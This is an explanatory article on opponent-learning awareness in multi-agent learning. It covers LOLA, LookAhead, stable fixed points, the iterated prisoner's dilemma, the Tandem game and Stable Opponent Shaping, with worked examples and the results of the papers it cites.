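# Opponent-learning awareness and the regress of higher-order learning models

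## What changes when the other player is learning too?

A learning algorithm has opponent-learning awareness when it bases its next update on a prediction of how another learner is about to change. "Opponent" here means any other agent, partner or rival. The term comes from multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn at once and the outcome for each depends on what the others do. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) named the idea and introduced an algorithm for it, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned to cooperate in a repeated game in which ordinary learners end up hurting each other.

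LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, one that doesn't predict how its opponent will learn. When two LOLA agents play each other, each is wrong about the other. Each could instead model the other as a LOLA agent, but once both do this, their models are wrong again, and the same happens with the next improvement.

### Two learners, two losses

Most work on this problem uses the differentiable game, a framework that Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) define for any number of players in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. In the two-player case, player 1 controls a list of real numbers θ₁, its parameters, and player 2 controls a list θ₂. A list may hold one number or all the weights of a neural network. Each player tries to minimize its own loss, L₁(θ₁, θ₂) or L₂(θ₁, θ₂), which depends on both lists. The losses need only be twice differentiable. Where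 agents collect rewards instead, the loss is the reward with its sign reversed.

The gradient ∇₁L₁ is the list of slopes of player 1's loss with respect to player 1's own parameters. A naive learner takes a small step against its own gradient and treats the other player as fixed:

θ₁ ← θ₁ − α∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂)

θ₂ ← θ₂ − α∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The positive number α is the learning rate. Most papers here give both players the same rate, so one symbol is enough. If the other player's strategy stays fixed, this is ordinary gradient descent, which finds local minima under mild conditions. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the naive learner as a training partner and a baseline.

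The smallest example of what goes wrong has one number per player. Player 1 controls x and has the loss xy; player 2 controls y and has the loss −xy. At the origin neither player can gain by moving alone, since with y = 0 the loss of player 1 is zero whatever x is, and likewise for player 2. It is the only such point, so one would hope that learning leads there. The two gradients are y and −x, and one simultaneous step gives

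(x, y) ← (x − αy, y + αx).

When we square and add the new coordinates, the cross terms cancel, leaving (1 + α²)(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α², which is greater than 1 for any positive learning rate α.

If α = 0.1 and the players start at (1, 0), player 1's loss is flat, so x stays at 1 while player 2 raises y to 0.1. Player 1 now has a reason to lower x and moves it to 0.99, but player 2 simultaneously raises y to 0.2. Each step would have been an improvement if the other player had stood still. After 100 steps the pair is about 1.6 times as far from the origin as at the start, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as far.

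Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the origin forever because ½(x² + y²) stays constant, much as energy does in a frictionless mechanical system, as Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*. The game is essentially matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A learner that keeps reducing a single loss cannot return to an earlier point. Here no single function has (y, −x) as its gradient, so the players are not descending a shared loss and can return to where they were.

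### Nash equilibria and stable fixed points

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its own loss by changing its own parameters alone. For losses with many hills and valleys, researchers use a weaker, local version, which only rules out improvement through small changes.

A learner should sometimes avoid a Nash equilibrium. If we change a sign so that both players have the loss xy, the origin is still a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can change its loss by moving alone from there. But the origin is a saddle point. If the players move in opposite directions together, with x = t and y = −t, both losses equal −t², which has no lower bound. Naive learners do well in this game. Each step multiplies the difference x − y by 1 + α and the sum x + y by 1 − α, so almost every start leads to ever lower losses, and only a start with x exactly equal to y leads to the origin. An algorithm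 that reliably found the Nash equilibrium here would be a bad algorithm. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) makes the same point about potential games in general, the well-behaved class in which all the players' gradients come from one shared function.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues therefore aim at a different target, the stable fixed point. A fixed point is one where every player's own gradient is zero, so that naive learners placed there do not move. To decide whether it is stable, one forms the matrix H of second derivatives, which records how each player's own slope changes when either player moves. For one number per player it is

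| | effect of moving x | effect of moving y |
|---|---|---|
| on player 1's slope | ∂²L₁/∂x² | ∂²L₁/∂x∂y |
| on player 2's slope | ∂²L₂/∂x∂y | ∂²L₂/∂y² |

The fixed point is stable if H is positive semi-definite, meaning that uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every displacement u. If the players are moved slightly in any direction from such a point, their next steps do not, to a first approximation, carry them further in that direction. The convergence proofs also need H to be invertible. When both losses are xy, the displacement (1, −1) gives uᵀHu = −2, so H is not positive semi-definite at the origin.

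In the first game, with losses xy and −xy, uᵀHu is zero for every u, so the origin just meets the stability condition uᵀHu ≥ 0. Yet naive learners spiral away from it, because each step is perpendicular to the line from the origin and so lands slightly farther out. A point can therefore be "stable" in this sense even if naive learners near it move away. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues chose the weak inequality because a strict one would exclude the origin of this game, which any sensible learner should reach.

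Neither stability nor local Nash equilibrium implies the other. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues give the losses x³ + xy and −xy, for which the origin is stable although player 1 can slightly reduce its loss by lowering x. They defend this classification by arguing that the gain would not last, since the xy terms dominate near the origin and player 2 would respond. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) used an earlier definition that required the inequality to hold throughout a neighbourhood of the point, which does make every stable point a local Nash equilibrium. The later, looser definition is the one that matters for the dispute over LOLA.

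### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The xy games show learners failing to settle. In the prisoner's dilemma naive learners do settle, usually on an outcome that both would gladly exchange for another. Two players each cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues use these rewards, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
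| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. The iterated game, in which the players play forever, has other equilibria. Each round of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.96, which is equivalent to a 4% chance that the game ends after each round. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − 0.96 gives an average reward per step, which is −1 if both players always cooperate and −2 if both always defect.

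A player in this setting remembers only the last round. Its policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first move, and one for each of the four ways in which the last round can have gone. Foerster and colleagues justify the short memory by a result of Press and Dyson, that a player with a good one-round strategy can in effect force the game to be played that way. Two policies recur throughout the literature (the first letter is the player's own last move):

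| | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat or for both to defect permanently, and there are infinitely many other equilibria. Against a permanent defector, cooperating lowers a player's payoff for the round from −2 to −3. Against tit-for-tat, switching to permanent defection earns 0 once and −2 in every later round, an average of −1.92, compared with −1 for continued cooperation.

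The iterated game is also a differentiable game. Each player has five parameters, which are real numbers, and each is mapped to a probability between 0 and 1. The average reward has an exact formula, (1 − γ)pᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹r, where γ is the discount, p holds the probabilities of the four possible first rounds, P the transition probabilities between these kinds of round, and r the four rewards. One can differentiate this formula without playing any rounds.

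Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on the exact gradients, 50 times from random starts. The average reward at the end was −1.98, which is practically mutual defection. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating lowers a player's reward by one point in the current round, whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation raises it by two. Suppose the other player reacts only to the last move against it, and is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection by a margin d. Then cooperating now loses 1 point and gains 2 × 0.96 × d in the next round, so it increases the player's total reward only if d is above roughly 0.52. Randomly chosen policies seldom reciprocate that strongly, so both learners drift towards defection. Either could do better by reciprocating strongly enough that the other learns to cooperate, but a naive learner's gradient has no term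 for what the other will learn.

Naive learning does not always lead to defection. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports simulations of a population of learners whose policies respond only to the other player's last move. With uniform learning rates, the population ended in unconditional defection. With varied rates, it converged to generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, because some slow learners were still strongly reciprocal by the time the fast ones had turned to defection. Because this result depends on unequal learning rates in a population, it does not change the finding for two equally fast learners.

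### Predicting the other's step

A player can respond to a forecast of the other's next strategy instead of treating the current one as fixed. *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (Zhang and Lesser, 2010) developed this idea seven years before LOLA. Its learner knows the other player's current strategy and gradient, forecasts the other's strategy after a short gradient step, and computes its own gradient against that forecast. For games with two players and two actions, earlier work had shown that the average payoffs of plain gradient learners converge, but their strategies may cycle forever. Zhang and Lesser proved that forecasting makes the strategies in these games converge to a Nash equilibrium, even if only one player forecasts, provided the forecast does not look too far ahead.

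The effect can be checked on the losses xy and −xy. Player 1 expects y to become y + αx and moves x by −α(y + αx). Player 2 expects x to become x − αy and moves y by α(x − αy). The squared distance from the origin now changes by a factor of 1 − α² + α⁴, which is below 1 whenever α is, so the spiral turns inward. Later authors named this method LookAhead. A LookAhead player treats its forecast as fixed and ignores how its own choice might alter the other player's step. LOLA accounts for this effect and chooses an update partly for its influence on what the other player learns, a practice now known as opponent shaping.

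But in both methods, the forecast is wrong when the other player also forecasts. In the example, player 1 expects y to move by αx, but it moves by αx − α²y because player 2 is anticipating too. Player 1 can correct for this and expect αx − α²y. If player 2 makes the same correction, its step becomes αx − α²y − α³x, and player 1's forecast is off by α³x.

The same difficulty arises whenever two players each try to allow for the other's next learning step. Player 2's step depends on what player 2 predicts about player 1. So player 1's prediction has to include player 2's prediction of player 1, which has to include player 1's prediction of player 2, and so on without end. If both players stop at the same depth, each player's model of the other is one level too simple.

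Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) explain in *COLA* that LOLA assumes a naive opponent, second-order LOLA assumes a LOLA opponent, and each higher order assumes an opponent one order below it. Foerster and colleagues had already asked in 2017 whether their method, LOLA, would set off an "arms race" of ever higher-order corrections.

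## How does LOLA differentiate through another agent's learning step?

LOLA starts from the same forecast as LookAhead. Player 1 assumes that player 2 is a naive learner, whose next step will be

Δθ₂ = −α∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂).

The α in this formula is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that player 1 assumes for player 2. It can differ from player 2's actual learning rate, though most analyses set the two equal. A naive learner reduces L₁(θ₁, θ₂), while a LOLA learner reduces L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its loss after player 2 has taken the predicted step.

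The predicted step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because the slope of player 2's loss depends on what player 1 is doing. LOLA includes this dependence in the derivative, while LookAhead leaves it out.

In a simple two-player game, player 1 controls x and has the loss y², while player 2 controls y and has the loss xy. Player 1's loss doesn't contain x, so its gradient is zero everywhere and a naive learner never changes x. A LookAhead learner forecasts that y will change by −αx, where α is the learning rate, but it treats that forecast as a fixed number, so it never changes x either. A LOLA learner substitutes the forecast into its loss before differentiating. The loss becomes (y − αx)², with derivative −2α(y − αx) with respect to x. If α = 0.1 and the players start at x = 0 and y = 1, the derivative is −0.2 and player 1 raises x to 0.02. Player 2's gradient is then positive, so its next step lowers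 y.

On that first step, however, y stays at 1 because player 2 computes its step from the old value of x. Letcher and colleagues object to LOLA on this ground. LOLA's derivative treats player 2's step as a response to parameters that player 1 is still choosing, but player 2 cannot see them until one step later. The influence also lasts too long in this game. When y reaches zero, x is still positive, so player 2 keeps pushing y down. LOLA's loss accounts for only one step ahead.

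### The three parts of the update

Foerster and colleagues did not differentiate the shifted loss directly. They assumed that the predicted step is small and used a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the loss after the step by the current loss plus slope times step:

L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ L₁ + (∇₂L₁)ᵀΔθ₂ = L₁ − α(∇₂L₁)ᵀ∇₂L₂

Here ∇₂L₁ is the slope of player 1's loss in player 2's parameters, or how much player 1 cares about each thing that player 2 might change. Both factors of the product depend on θ₁, so the product rule gives two terms in addition to player 1's ordinary gradient:

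∇₁L₁ − α(∇₁∇₂L₁)∇₂L₂ − α(∇₁∇₂L₂)∇₂L₁

∇₁∇₂L is a matrix of mixed second derivatives, with one row for each of player 1's parameters and one column for each of player 2's. Player 1 multiplies the whole expression by its own learning rate and subtracts the result from θ₁.

The first term of the update is the own gradient, which a naive learner would follow. The second, the anticipation term, corrects the own gradient to account for player 2's parameters after its learning step. The third, the shaping term, comes from differentiating that step. With more than two players, the update has one anticipation term and one shaping term for each other player.

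The original 2017 version of LOLA lacks the anticipation term. Foerster and colleagues wanted the method to focus on shaping, so they treated ∇₂L₁ as a constant when they differentiated and left the effect of the missing term to future work. Letcher and colleagues restored the term a year later and pointed out that it also appears in LOLA-DiCE, a version of LOLA built on a 2018 technique for estimating higher derivatives from samples. Willi and colleagues also include it, but *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) still omits it from the LOLA update.

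| Method | Own gradient | Anticipation term | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | yes | no | no |
| LookAhead | yes | yes | no |
| LOLA, 2017 form | yes | no | yes |
| LOLA, later form | yes | yes | yes |

How much the omission matters depends on the game. If the losses are exact opposites, L₂ = −L₁, the anticipation term and the shaping term are the same vector. They are also equal if the two players share one loss. In both kinds of game, the 2017 form of LOLA therefore takes the same steps as LookAhead. The two methods take different steps only where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

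With the losses xy and −xy, for example, player 1's own gradient is y and each of the other two terms is αx. The 2017 form and LookAhead both use y + αx, which multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 − α² + α⁴ at each step. The later form uses y + 2αx, which multiplies it by 1 − 3α² + 4α⁴. If α = 0.1, these factors are 0.990 and 0.970, so the later form spirals in about three times as fast.

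Willi and colleagues call the expanded version Taylor LOLA and the unexpanded one exact LOLA. Exact LOLA differentiates L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) directly, so it evaluates the gradients of player 1's loss at player 2's predicted parameters. The two versions nearly agree when the predicted step is small but can diverge when it is large. In the game with losses y² and xy, exact LOLA stops raising x once αx = y, because player 2's next step would then bring y to zero. Taylor LOLA's derivative with respect to x is −2αy, which does not depend on x, so it keeps raising x as long as y is positive.

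The 2017 paper uses "exact" in another sense, to mean only that agents compute the derivatives from a formula instead of estimating them from play. Its "LOLA-Ex" agents still follow the Taylor rule without anticipation. Below, "exact gradients" has the 2017 paper's meaning.

### Why the shaping term favours reciprocity

OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains the shaping term with two players, Alice and Bob. The term multiplies the effect of Bob's policy on Alice's return by the effect of Alice's policy on Bob's learning step. The product gives the direction in which Alice should change her policy so that Bob learns something that benefits her.

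In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the first factor is my gain from your cooperation. I gain two points immediately and, if I cooperate in return, lose at most 0.96 points in the next round, so the factor is positive.

The second factor is the effect of my policy on your incentive to cooperate. Suppose I react only to your last move, and cooperate with probability p if you cooperated and q if you defected. By the earlier calculation, cooperating now brings you 1.92(p − q) in the next round. Raising p by 0.1 therefore increases your incentive to cooperate by 0.192, and raising q by 0.1 reduces it by the same amount. (This leaves out the smaller effect of my policy on how often each situation comes up.) The shaping term therefore pushes p up and q down, toward tit-for-tat.

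At first, my own gradient and the shaping term both lower q, making me less likely to forgive a defection. They conflict on p. My own gradient lowers p as long as you reciprocate too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile for me, so the result depends on the size of the shaping term, which in turn depends on the look-ahead rate. If we are both LOLA learners, this conflict can disappear, because your shaping term strengthens your reciprocity just as mine strengthens my own. Once your margin passes 0.52, my own gradient also favours cooperation, and from there even a naive learner would keep moving towards it.

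LOLA can shape an opponent's learning only when policies respond to past play. In a single round, no change in my policy alters your incentive to defect, so the matrix ∇₁∇₂L₂ is zero. ∇₁∇₂L₁ is also zero, so LOLA takes the same step as naive learning.

LOLA does not require player 1 to care about player 2. Player 2's payoffs enter player 1's update only as information about how player 2 will learn. Letcher and colleagues describe the shaping term similarly: player 1 chooses parameters that align player 2's learning step with the direction in which player 1's loss falls fastest. In the prisoner's dilemma, that direction is more cooperation by player 2, which player 1 gets by rewarding cooperation.

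### Estimating the update from play

Unlike the iterated prisoner's dilemma, most games have no formula for the average reward, so the players have to estimate the gradients by playing many episodes. Before LOLA, Metz and colleagues (2016) had differentiated through several of an opponent's learning steps in generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce data and another to tell that data from real data. According to Foerster and colleagues, that method needs a loss that is differentiable from end to end, which reinforcement learning generally doesn't provide.

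The standard solution for the own gradient is the policy gradient. Write R₁ for player 1's discounted return in an episode, and log π₁ for the logarithm of the probability that player 1's policy gave to the actions it took in that episode. Then

∇₁E[R₁] = E[R₁ ∇₁ log π₁].

The vector ∇₁ log π₁ is the change in player 1's parameters that would make its actions in the episode more probable. Averaging this vector over many episodes, weighted by return, gives the slope of expected return without differentiating the game itself.

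Foerster and colleagues extended the idea to the mixed second derivatives in the shaping term. The players choose their actions independently, so the probability of an episode is a product of three factors: one for player 1's policy, one for player 2's policy and one for the environment. A derivative with respect to θ₁ affects only the first factor and a derivative with respect to θ₂ only the second, which gives

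∇₁∇₂E[R₂] = E[R₂ (∇₁ log π₁)(∇₂ log π₂)ᵀ].

If player 2 earns more in the episodes where it cooperated and player 1 then reciprocated, this average reflects that player 1's reciprocity makes cooperation more rewarding for player 2. The version used in practice pairs each reward only with the actions taken up to that moment, because later actions cannot have caused it. The estimate is correct on average but noisy for any single batch of episodes, because the formula multiplies two random sums. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes and kept the policies fixed within each batch. According to OpenAI's announcement, the method works best with large batches and full episodes, so it uses a lot of memory and computing time.

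The estimator still contains ∇₂ log π₂, so player 1 needs player 2's parameters. In the version with opponent modelling, player 1 estimates them by recording player 2's actions in each situation and finding the parameters θ̂₂ that make those actions most probable. It then uses θ̂₂ in place of θ₂ throughout the update. Because player 2 is learning, Foerster and colleagues fitted the model step by step to the most recent play.

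The fitted model can copy the behaviour of a neural network without recovering its parameters. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the parameter list but not the behaviour, so play alone cannot reveal which version player 2 has. Foerster and colleagues say that using estimated parameters adds both noise and systematic error to the update. The same problem arises in work on how an update depends on the way a policy is parameterized.

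### The experiments of 2017

The main experiment compared naive learning and LOLA, each with exact gradients and with gradients estimated from play. For each of these four learning rules, it trained 50 pairs of players on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and another 50 on iterated matching pennies. Both players in a pair used the same rule. In matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time, so Foerster and colleagues counted how often the players reached it.

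| Pair | Tit-for-tat (prisoner's dilemma) | Average reward (prisoner's dilemma) | Nash equilibrium (matching pennies) | Average reward (matching pennies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 (0.14) | 0.0% | 0 (0.37) |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 (0.19) | 98.8% | 0 (0.02) |
| Naive, estimated gradients | 20.0% | −1.98 (0.00) | 13.2% | 0 (0.19) |
| LOLA, estimated gradients | 66.4% | −1.17 (0.34) | 93.2% | 0 (0.06) |

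In the prisoner's dilemma, the LOLA pairs scored close to −1, the score for constant mutual cooperation, while the naive pairs ended near mutual defection. When the gradients were estimated, the LOLA pairs scored about a tenth of a point lower and the runs were more uneven.

The tit-for-tat percentages are hard to interpret. They cannot be shares of the 50 runs, because 81.0% of 50 is 40.5. The rewards don't fit that reading either. If a fifth of the naive pairs had ended in tit-for-tat and cooperated, the average naive reward would have been about −1.8, but it was −1.98, which is what one cooperating pair in 50 would produce. Foerster and colleagues do not define the score. Perhaps naive learners get some credit because permanent defection and tit-for-tat both respond to defection with defection. The learned policies are the safest evidence for reciprocity. Most LOLA players cooperated at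 the start and after the other had cooperated, and defected after the other had defected.

Two later groups obtained the same contrast. Lee and colleagues repeated the exact-gradient test in 2026 and found −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners. Letcher and colleagues ran 300 pairs with the later form of LOLA, which includes anticipation, and these also mostly learned tit-for-tat, while their LookAhead pairs mostly defected. This comparison is the strongest evidence that the shaping term produces the cooperation, since this form of LOLA and LookAhead differ only in that term. It also answers part of the question that Foerster and colleagues had left open, because it shows that putting the anticipation term back does not prevent tit-for-tat in this game.

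Matching pennies supports a weaker conclusion. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the average reward is always zero and the informative figure is the spread of results. Naive learners drifted towards nearly deterministic strategies, which the other player could exploit, and their results varied widely. LOLA learners settled at even odds. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA learner anticipates that exploiting the other's mistake will leave it open to exploitation at the next step. But when the players' losses are opposite, as they are here, the 2017 form of LOLA is the same rule as LookAhead. The stability therefore comes from predicting the other's step, which Zhang and Lesser's earlier method also did, and is not evidence for shaping.

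Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA and naive learners in different pairings. Two naive learners averaged a reward of −1.99 each, and two LOLA learners averaged −1.04 each. When a LOLA learner played a naive one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. In these tests, switching from naive learning to LOLA raised a player's own reward whichever rule the other player used. LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, yet it did better against another LOLA learner, where that assumption is wrong.

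In a round-robin tournament, LOLA with exact gradients played against four older algorithms. Two were Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action from the rewards it has brought, and one of these also tracked the other player's actions. The third was policy hill-climbing, which gradually shifts probability towards the action with the best estimated value. The fourth was WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), which learns slowly while winning and quickly while losing. Each pairing lasted 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. LOLA had the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished near the middle in matching pennies. LOLA had an advantage because it used both players' exact value functions, while the others learned from the rewards they received.

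Lee and colleagues held a tournament that removed part of this advantage. Their version of LOLA saw only the other player's actions and the two payoff tables, and fitted a model of the other player's policy. Each pairing had 128 separate learning runs, each with 50 matches of 20 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 per round, LOLA averaged 1.96 and came second of nine, behind Lee and colleagues' own new method at 2.18. In matching pennies it came sixth of seven, ahead of only the naive learner, and narrowly lost their direct encounter. LOLA's 2017 ranking in the prisoner's dilemma has therefore held up reasonably well against newer competitors and with less information, but its matching-pennies result has gone from middling to poor.

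### The Coin Game

The last experiment tested whether LOLA works with neural networks in a game where cooperating takes several moves. In the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich devised, a red and a blue player move around a small grid. A coin of random colour appears, and when someone picks it up, another appears elsewhere. Picking up any coin earns one point, but if the coin has the other player's colour, that player loses two. If both players collect every coin they can reach, each scores zero on average. Lerer and Peysakhovich had obtained reciprocity in this game by training a cooperative policy and a selfish one and writing a rule for switching between them, whereas LOLA had to learn it.

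Each player's policy was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier moves, with 32 hidden units and two convolutional layers to process the image of the grid. Over 10 training runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners that could access each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and those that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time. Since a coin of the wrong colour lowers the players' joint score by one point and a coin of the right colour raises it by one, these shares correspond to joint gains of about 0.6 and 0.2 points per coin, compared with 1 under full cooperation.

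These numbers deserve little weight. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which Foerster co-wrote, reports errors in the original Coin Game code, including one that made red always win when both players reached a coin together. It concludes that the 2017 results on this game cannot be reproduced. The drop from 80% to 60% is consistent with a noisy model of the opponent, but the experiment can't establish its size. The results on the matrix games do not depend on this code, and Lee and colleagues' replication supports them directly.

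### What a LOLA agent has to know

To compute the update, player 1 needs player 2's loss function, parameters and learning rate, and has to assume a learning rule. In a simulation all of this is available, because one program trains both players. Foerster and colleagues give fleets of autonomous cars as a natural setting for LOLA, since a company might collect driving data, retrain its policy and then deploy the new version. To apply LOLA there, a company would need to know what a rival's cars are trained to minimize and how large a step each retraining takes.

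LOLA can get only some of this information by observing its opponent. Opponent modelling estimates the opponent's parameters, with the loss of accuracy described above, but LOLA still needs the rest. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, the LOLA entrant still received both payoff tables and assumed its opponent was a naive learner. OpenAI's announcement listed inferring other agents' rewards and network architectures as a goal for later work, and reported that LOLA can become unstable when it has to model its opponent.

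The shaping term in Taylor LOLA is proportional to the look-ahead rate, so a player that assumes twice its opponent's true learning rate attempts twice as much shaping as the opponent's learning warrants. No choice of rate corrects an error in the assumed learning rule. Two LOLA learners assume the wrong rule for each other at every step, including at points where neither has anything to gain by moving.

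## Why do two LOLA agents move away from good solutions?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners usually end up cooperating even though each has the wrong model of the other. Letcher and colleagues built a game in which two LOLA learners end up worse off than two naive learners. Each player controls a single number, so the failure is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The Tandem game

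Imagine a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. Player 1 pedals with force x and player 2 with force y, and a negative force means pedalling backwards. The tandem moves smoothly only if x is close to −y, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The slope of each player's loss in its own parameter is 2(x + y − 1), which is zero wherever x + y = 1. All four entries of H equal 2, so uᵀHu = 2(u₁ + u₂)², which is never negative. Every point on the line x + y = 1 is therefore a stable fixed point. On the line the losses are 1 − 2x and 2x − 1, so the players disagree about which point is best, but their average loss is 0. Each step of naive learning multiplies x + y − 1 by 1 − 4α, so naive learners approach the line from any starting point if α is below 1/2.

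Two LOLA learners placed on the line move off it. Player 1's loss has slope 2(x + y) with respect to y, which is 2 on the line, so player 1 would gain if player 2 pedalled less. Raising x by one unit raises player 2's slope by 2, and a naive player 2 would respond by lowering y. Multiplying player 1's slope by this 2 gives 4(x + y), or 4 on the line. By symmetry the product is the same for player 2, so the shaping term on the line is (4, 4) before the factor −α. The own gradient and the anticipation term are both zero there, so nothing offsets the shaping term, and each player raises its parameter by 4α².

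Writing s for x + y, the Taylor form of LOLA gives both players the gradient

2(s − 1) − 4α(s − 1) − 4αs = 2[(1 − 4α)s − (1 − 2α)].

This is zero at s = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α). If α = 0.1, the pair settles at x + y = 4/3, where the average loss, s² − s, is 4/9. Both players always make the same update, so x − y never changes. Each LOLA player therefore ends up with a loss exactly 4/9 higher than if both had been naive learners starting from the same point.

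A smaller learning rate α reduces the average loss at the resting point, which is about 2α when α is small, but it also slows learning. The resting value of x + y exceeds 1 only when α is below 1/4, not for every positive α as Letcher and colleagues state. At 1/4 and above, LOLA pairs do not settle, and x + y becomes unbounded from almost every starting point.

### Arrogance

Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Each player pushes forward on the assumption that the other will give way.

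Suppose α = 0.1 and both players start at 1/2, where both losses are zero. Player 1 raises x to 0.54. If player 2 were naive, it would stay at 0.5 on that step and then lower y to 0.492, and player 1's loss would fall to about −0.015. But player 2 makes the same calculation and also moves to 0.54, so both losses rise to about 0.086.

The players keep pedaling harder until x + y = 4/3. At that point, each player's own slope is 2/3, which by itself would make the player pedal less. The anticipation and shaping terms cancel this slope because each player forecasts that the other is about to lower its parameter by 0.067. Neither player moves, so both forecasts are wrong, and the players repeat them at every later step.

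The same push helps a LOLA player against a naive learner. If player 1 uses LOLA and player 2 is naive, x + y settles at 1.125 when α = 0.1. From then on, x rises by 0.025 per step and y falls by 0.025. The LOLA player's loss falls without limit, while the naive player's loss rises.

LOLA moves away from a fixed point only if a player would still gain from a change in the other's parameters and can influence that change. If the two losses are exact opposites, or if the players share one loss, player 1 has nothing to gain from moving player 2 wherever player 2's own slope is zero, so the shaping term vanishes. In *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Letcher (2018) proved that LOLA converges to stable fixed points from nearby starts in both kinds of game, for small enough α. The Tandem game is neither kind, because the riders share one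 part of their loss and differ on the rest.

Leaving a fixed point can also help both players. Letcher gives the example losses xy − y and −xy + x. The only fixed point is the origin, where both losses are zero. The extra terms −y and x each depend only on the other player's parameter, so they affect LOLA's gradient but not a naive learner's. For any α below 1/2, two LOLA learners settle at a different point where both losses are negative, a gain that a learning rule that keeps every fixed point would miss.

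Without knowing the game in advance, one can't tell whether LOLA's departure from a stable fixed point will help or hurt. In 2024, *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* still named the failure to maintain stable fixed points as LOLA's limitation.

### What LookAhead keeps and loses

The simplest remedy is to delete the shaping term, which leaves LookAhead. In the Tandem game, both players' gradients become 2(1 − 2α)(x + y − 1), which is zero on the line x + y = 1. LookAhead's gradient is also zero at the fixed points of any other differentiable game. Each player's own gradient is zero there by definition, and the anticipation term is a multiple of the other player's own gradient, so it is zero too.

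The deletion also removes the objection to LOLA's timing, because a LookAhead player's forecast uses only parameters that the other player can already see. Letcher derived LookAhead from this objection before finding that Zhang and Lesser had already published the method.

Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges to stable fixed points in every differentiable game, provided the players start close enough, α is small enough and H is invertible. The proof tracks how one step changes a small displacement from the fixed point. A naive step multiplies the displacement by I − αH, where I is the identity matrix. A LookAhead step multiplies it by I − α(I − αHₒ)H, where Hₒ is H with each player's second derivatives in its own parameters set to zero. For small α, repeated steps shrink the displacement if every eigenvalue of H, for naive steps, or of (I − αHₒ)H, for LookAhead steps, has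 a positive real part.

This explains why LookAhead spirals inward in the game with losses xy and −xy. In that game, H has eigenvalues i and −i, whose real part is zero, while LookAhead's matrix has eigenvalues α + i and α − i. The hard part of the proof is showing that the same correction works for every invertible, positive semi-definite H, with any number of players.

The theorem doesn't give an explicit upper bound on α. To estimate one, Letcher generated a million random matrices H, for two to five players with up to four parameters each, and searched for the largest α that still guaranteed convergence for each matrix. The median was 0.19 and the smallest was 0.03, from which Letcher concluded that a rate of about 0.1 usually works. This figure applies only to losses of a similar scale, since multiplying every loss by ten divides the largest permitted α by ten.

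The cost is cooperation, since without the shaping term LookAhead pairs mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues designed Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) to keep both the shaping and the fixed points. Its update is the LookAhead gradient plus p times the shaping term, where p is between 0 and 1. SOS is the same as LookAhead at p = 0 and LOLA at p = 1.

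A constant p doesn't solve the problem. In the Tandem game with α = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the pair settles at x + y = 8/7, closer to the line than with LOLA but still off it. Only a p near zero would nearly preserve the fixed points, and a p that small is almost the same as LookAhead. Letcher considered letting p decline over time, but any schedule would be arbitrary and would stop p from growing again when shaping became useful. Lowering p whenever a player's forecast of the other's step turned out wrong would have tied the amount of shaping to the mistake itself, but Letcher judged this too ad hoc.

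SOS instead calculates a value of p from each of two criteria at every step and uses the smaller one. Here g is the list of all players' LookAhead gradients, and c is the list of their shaping terms, including the factor −α.

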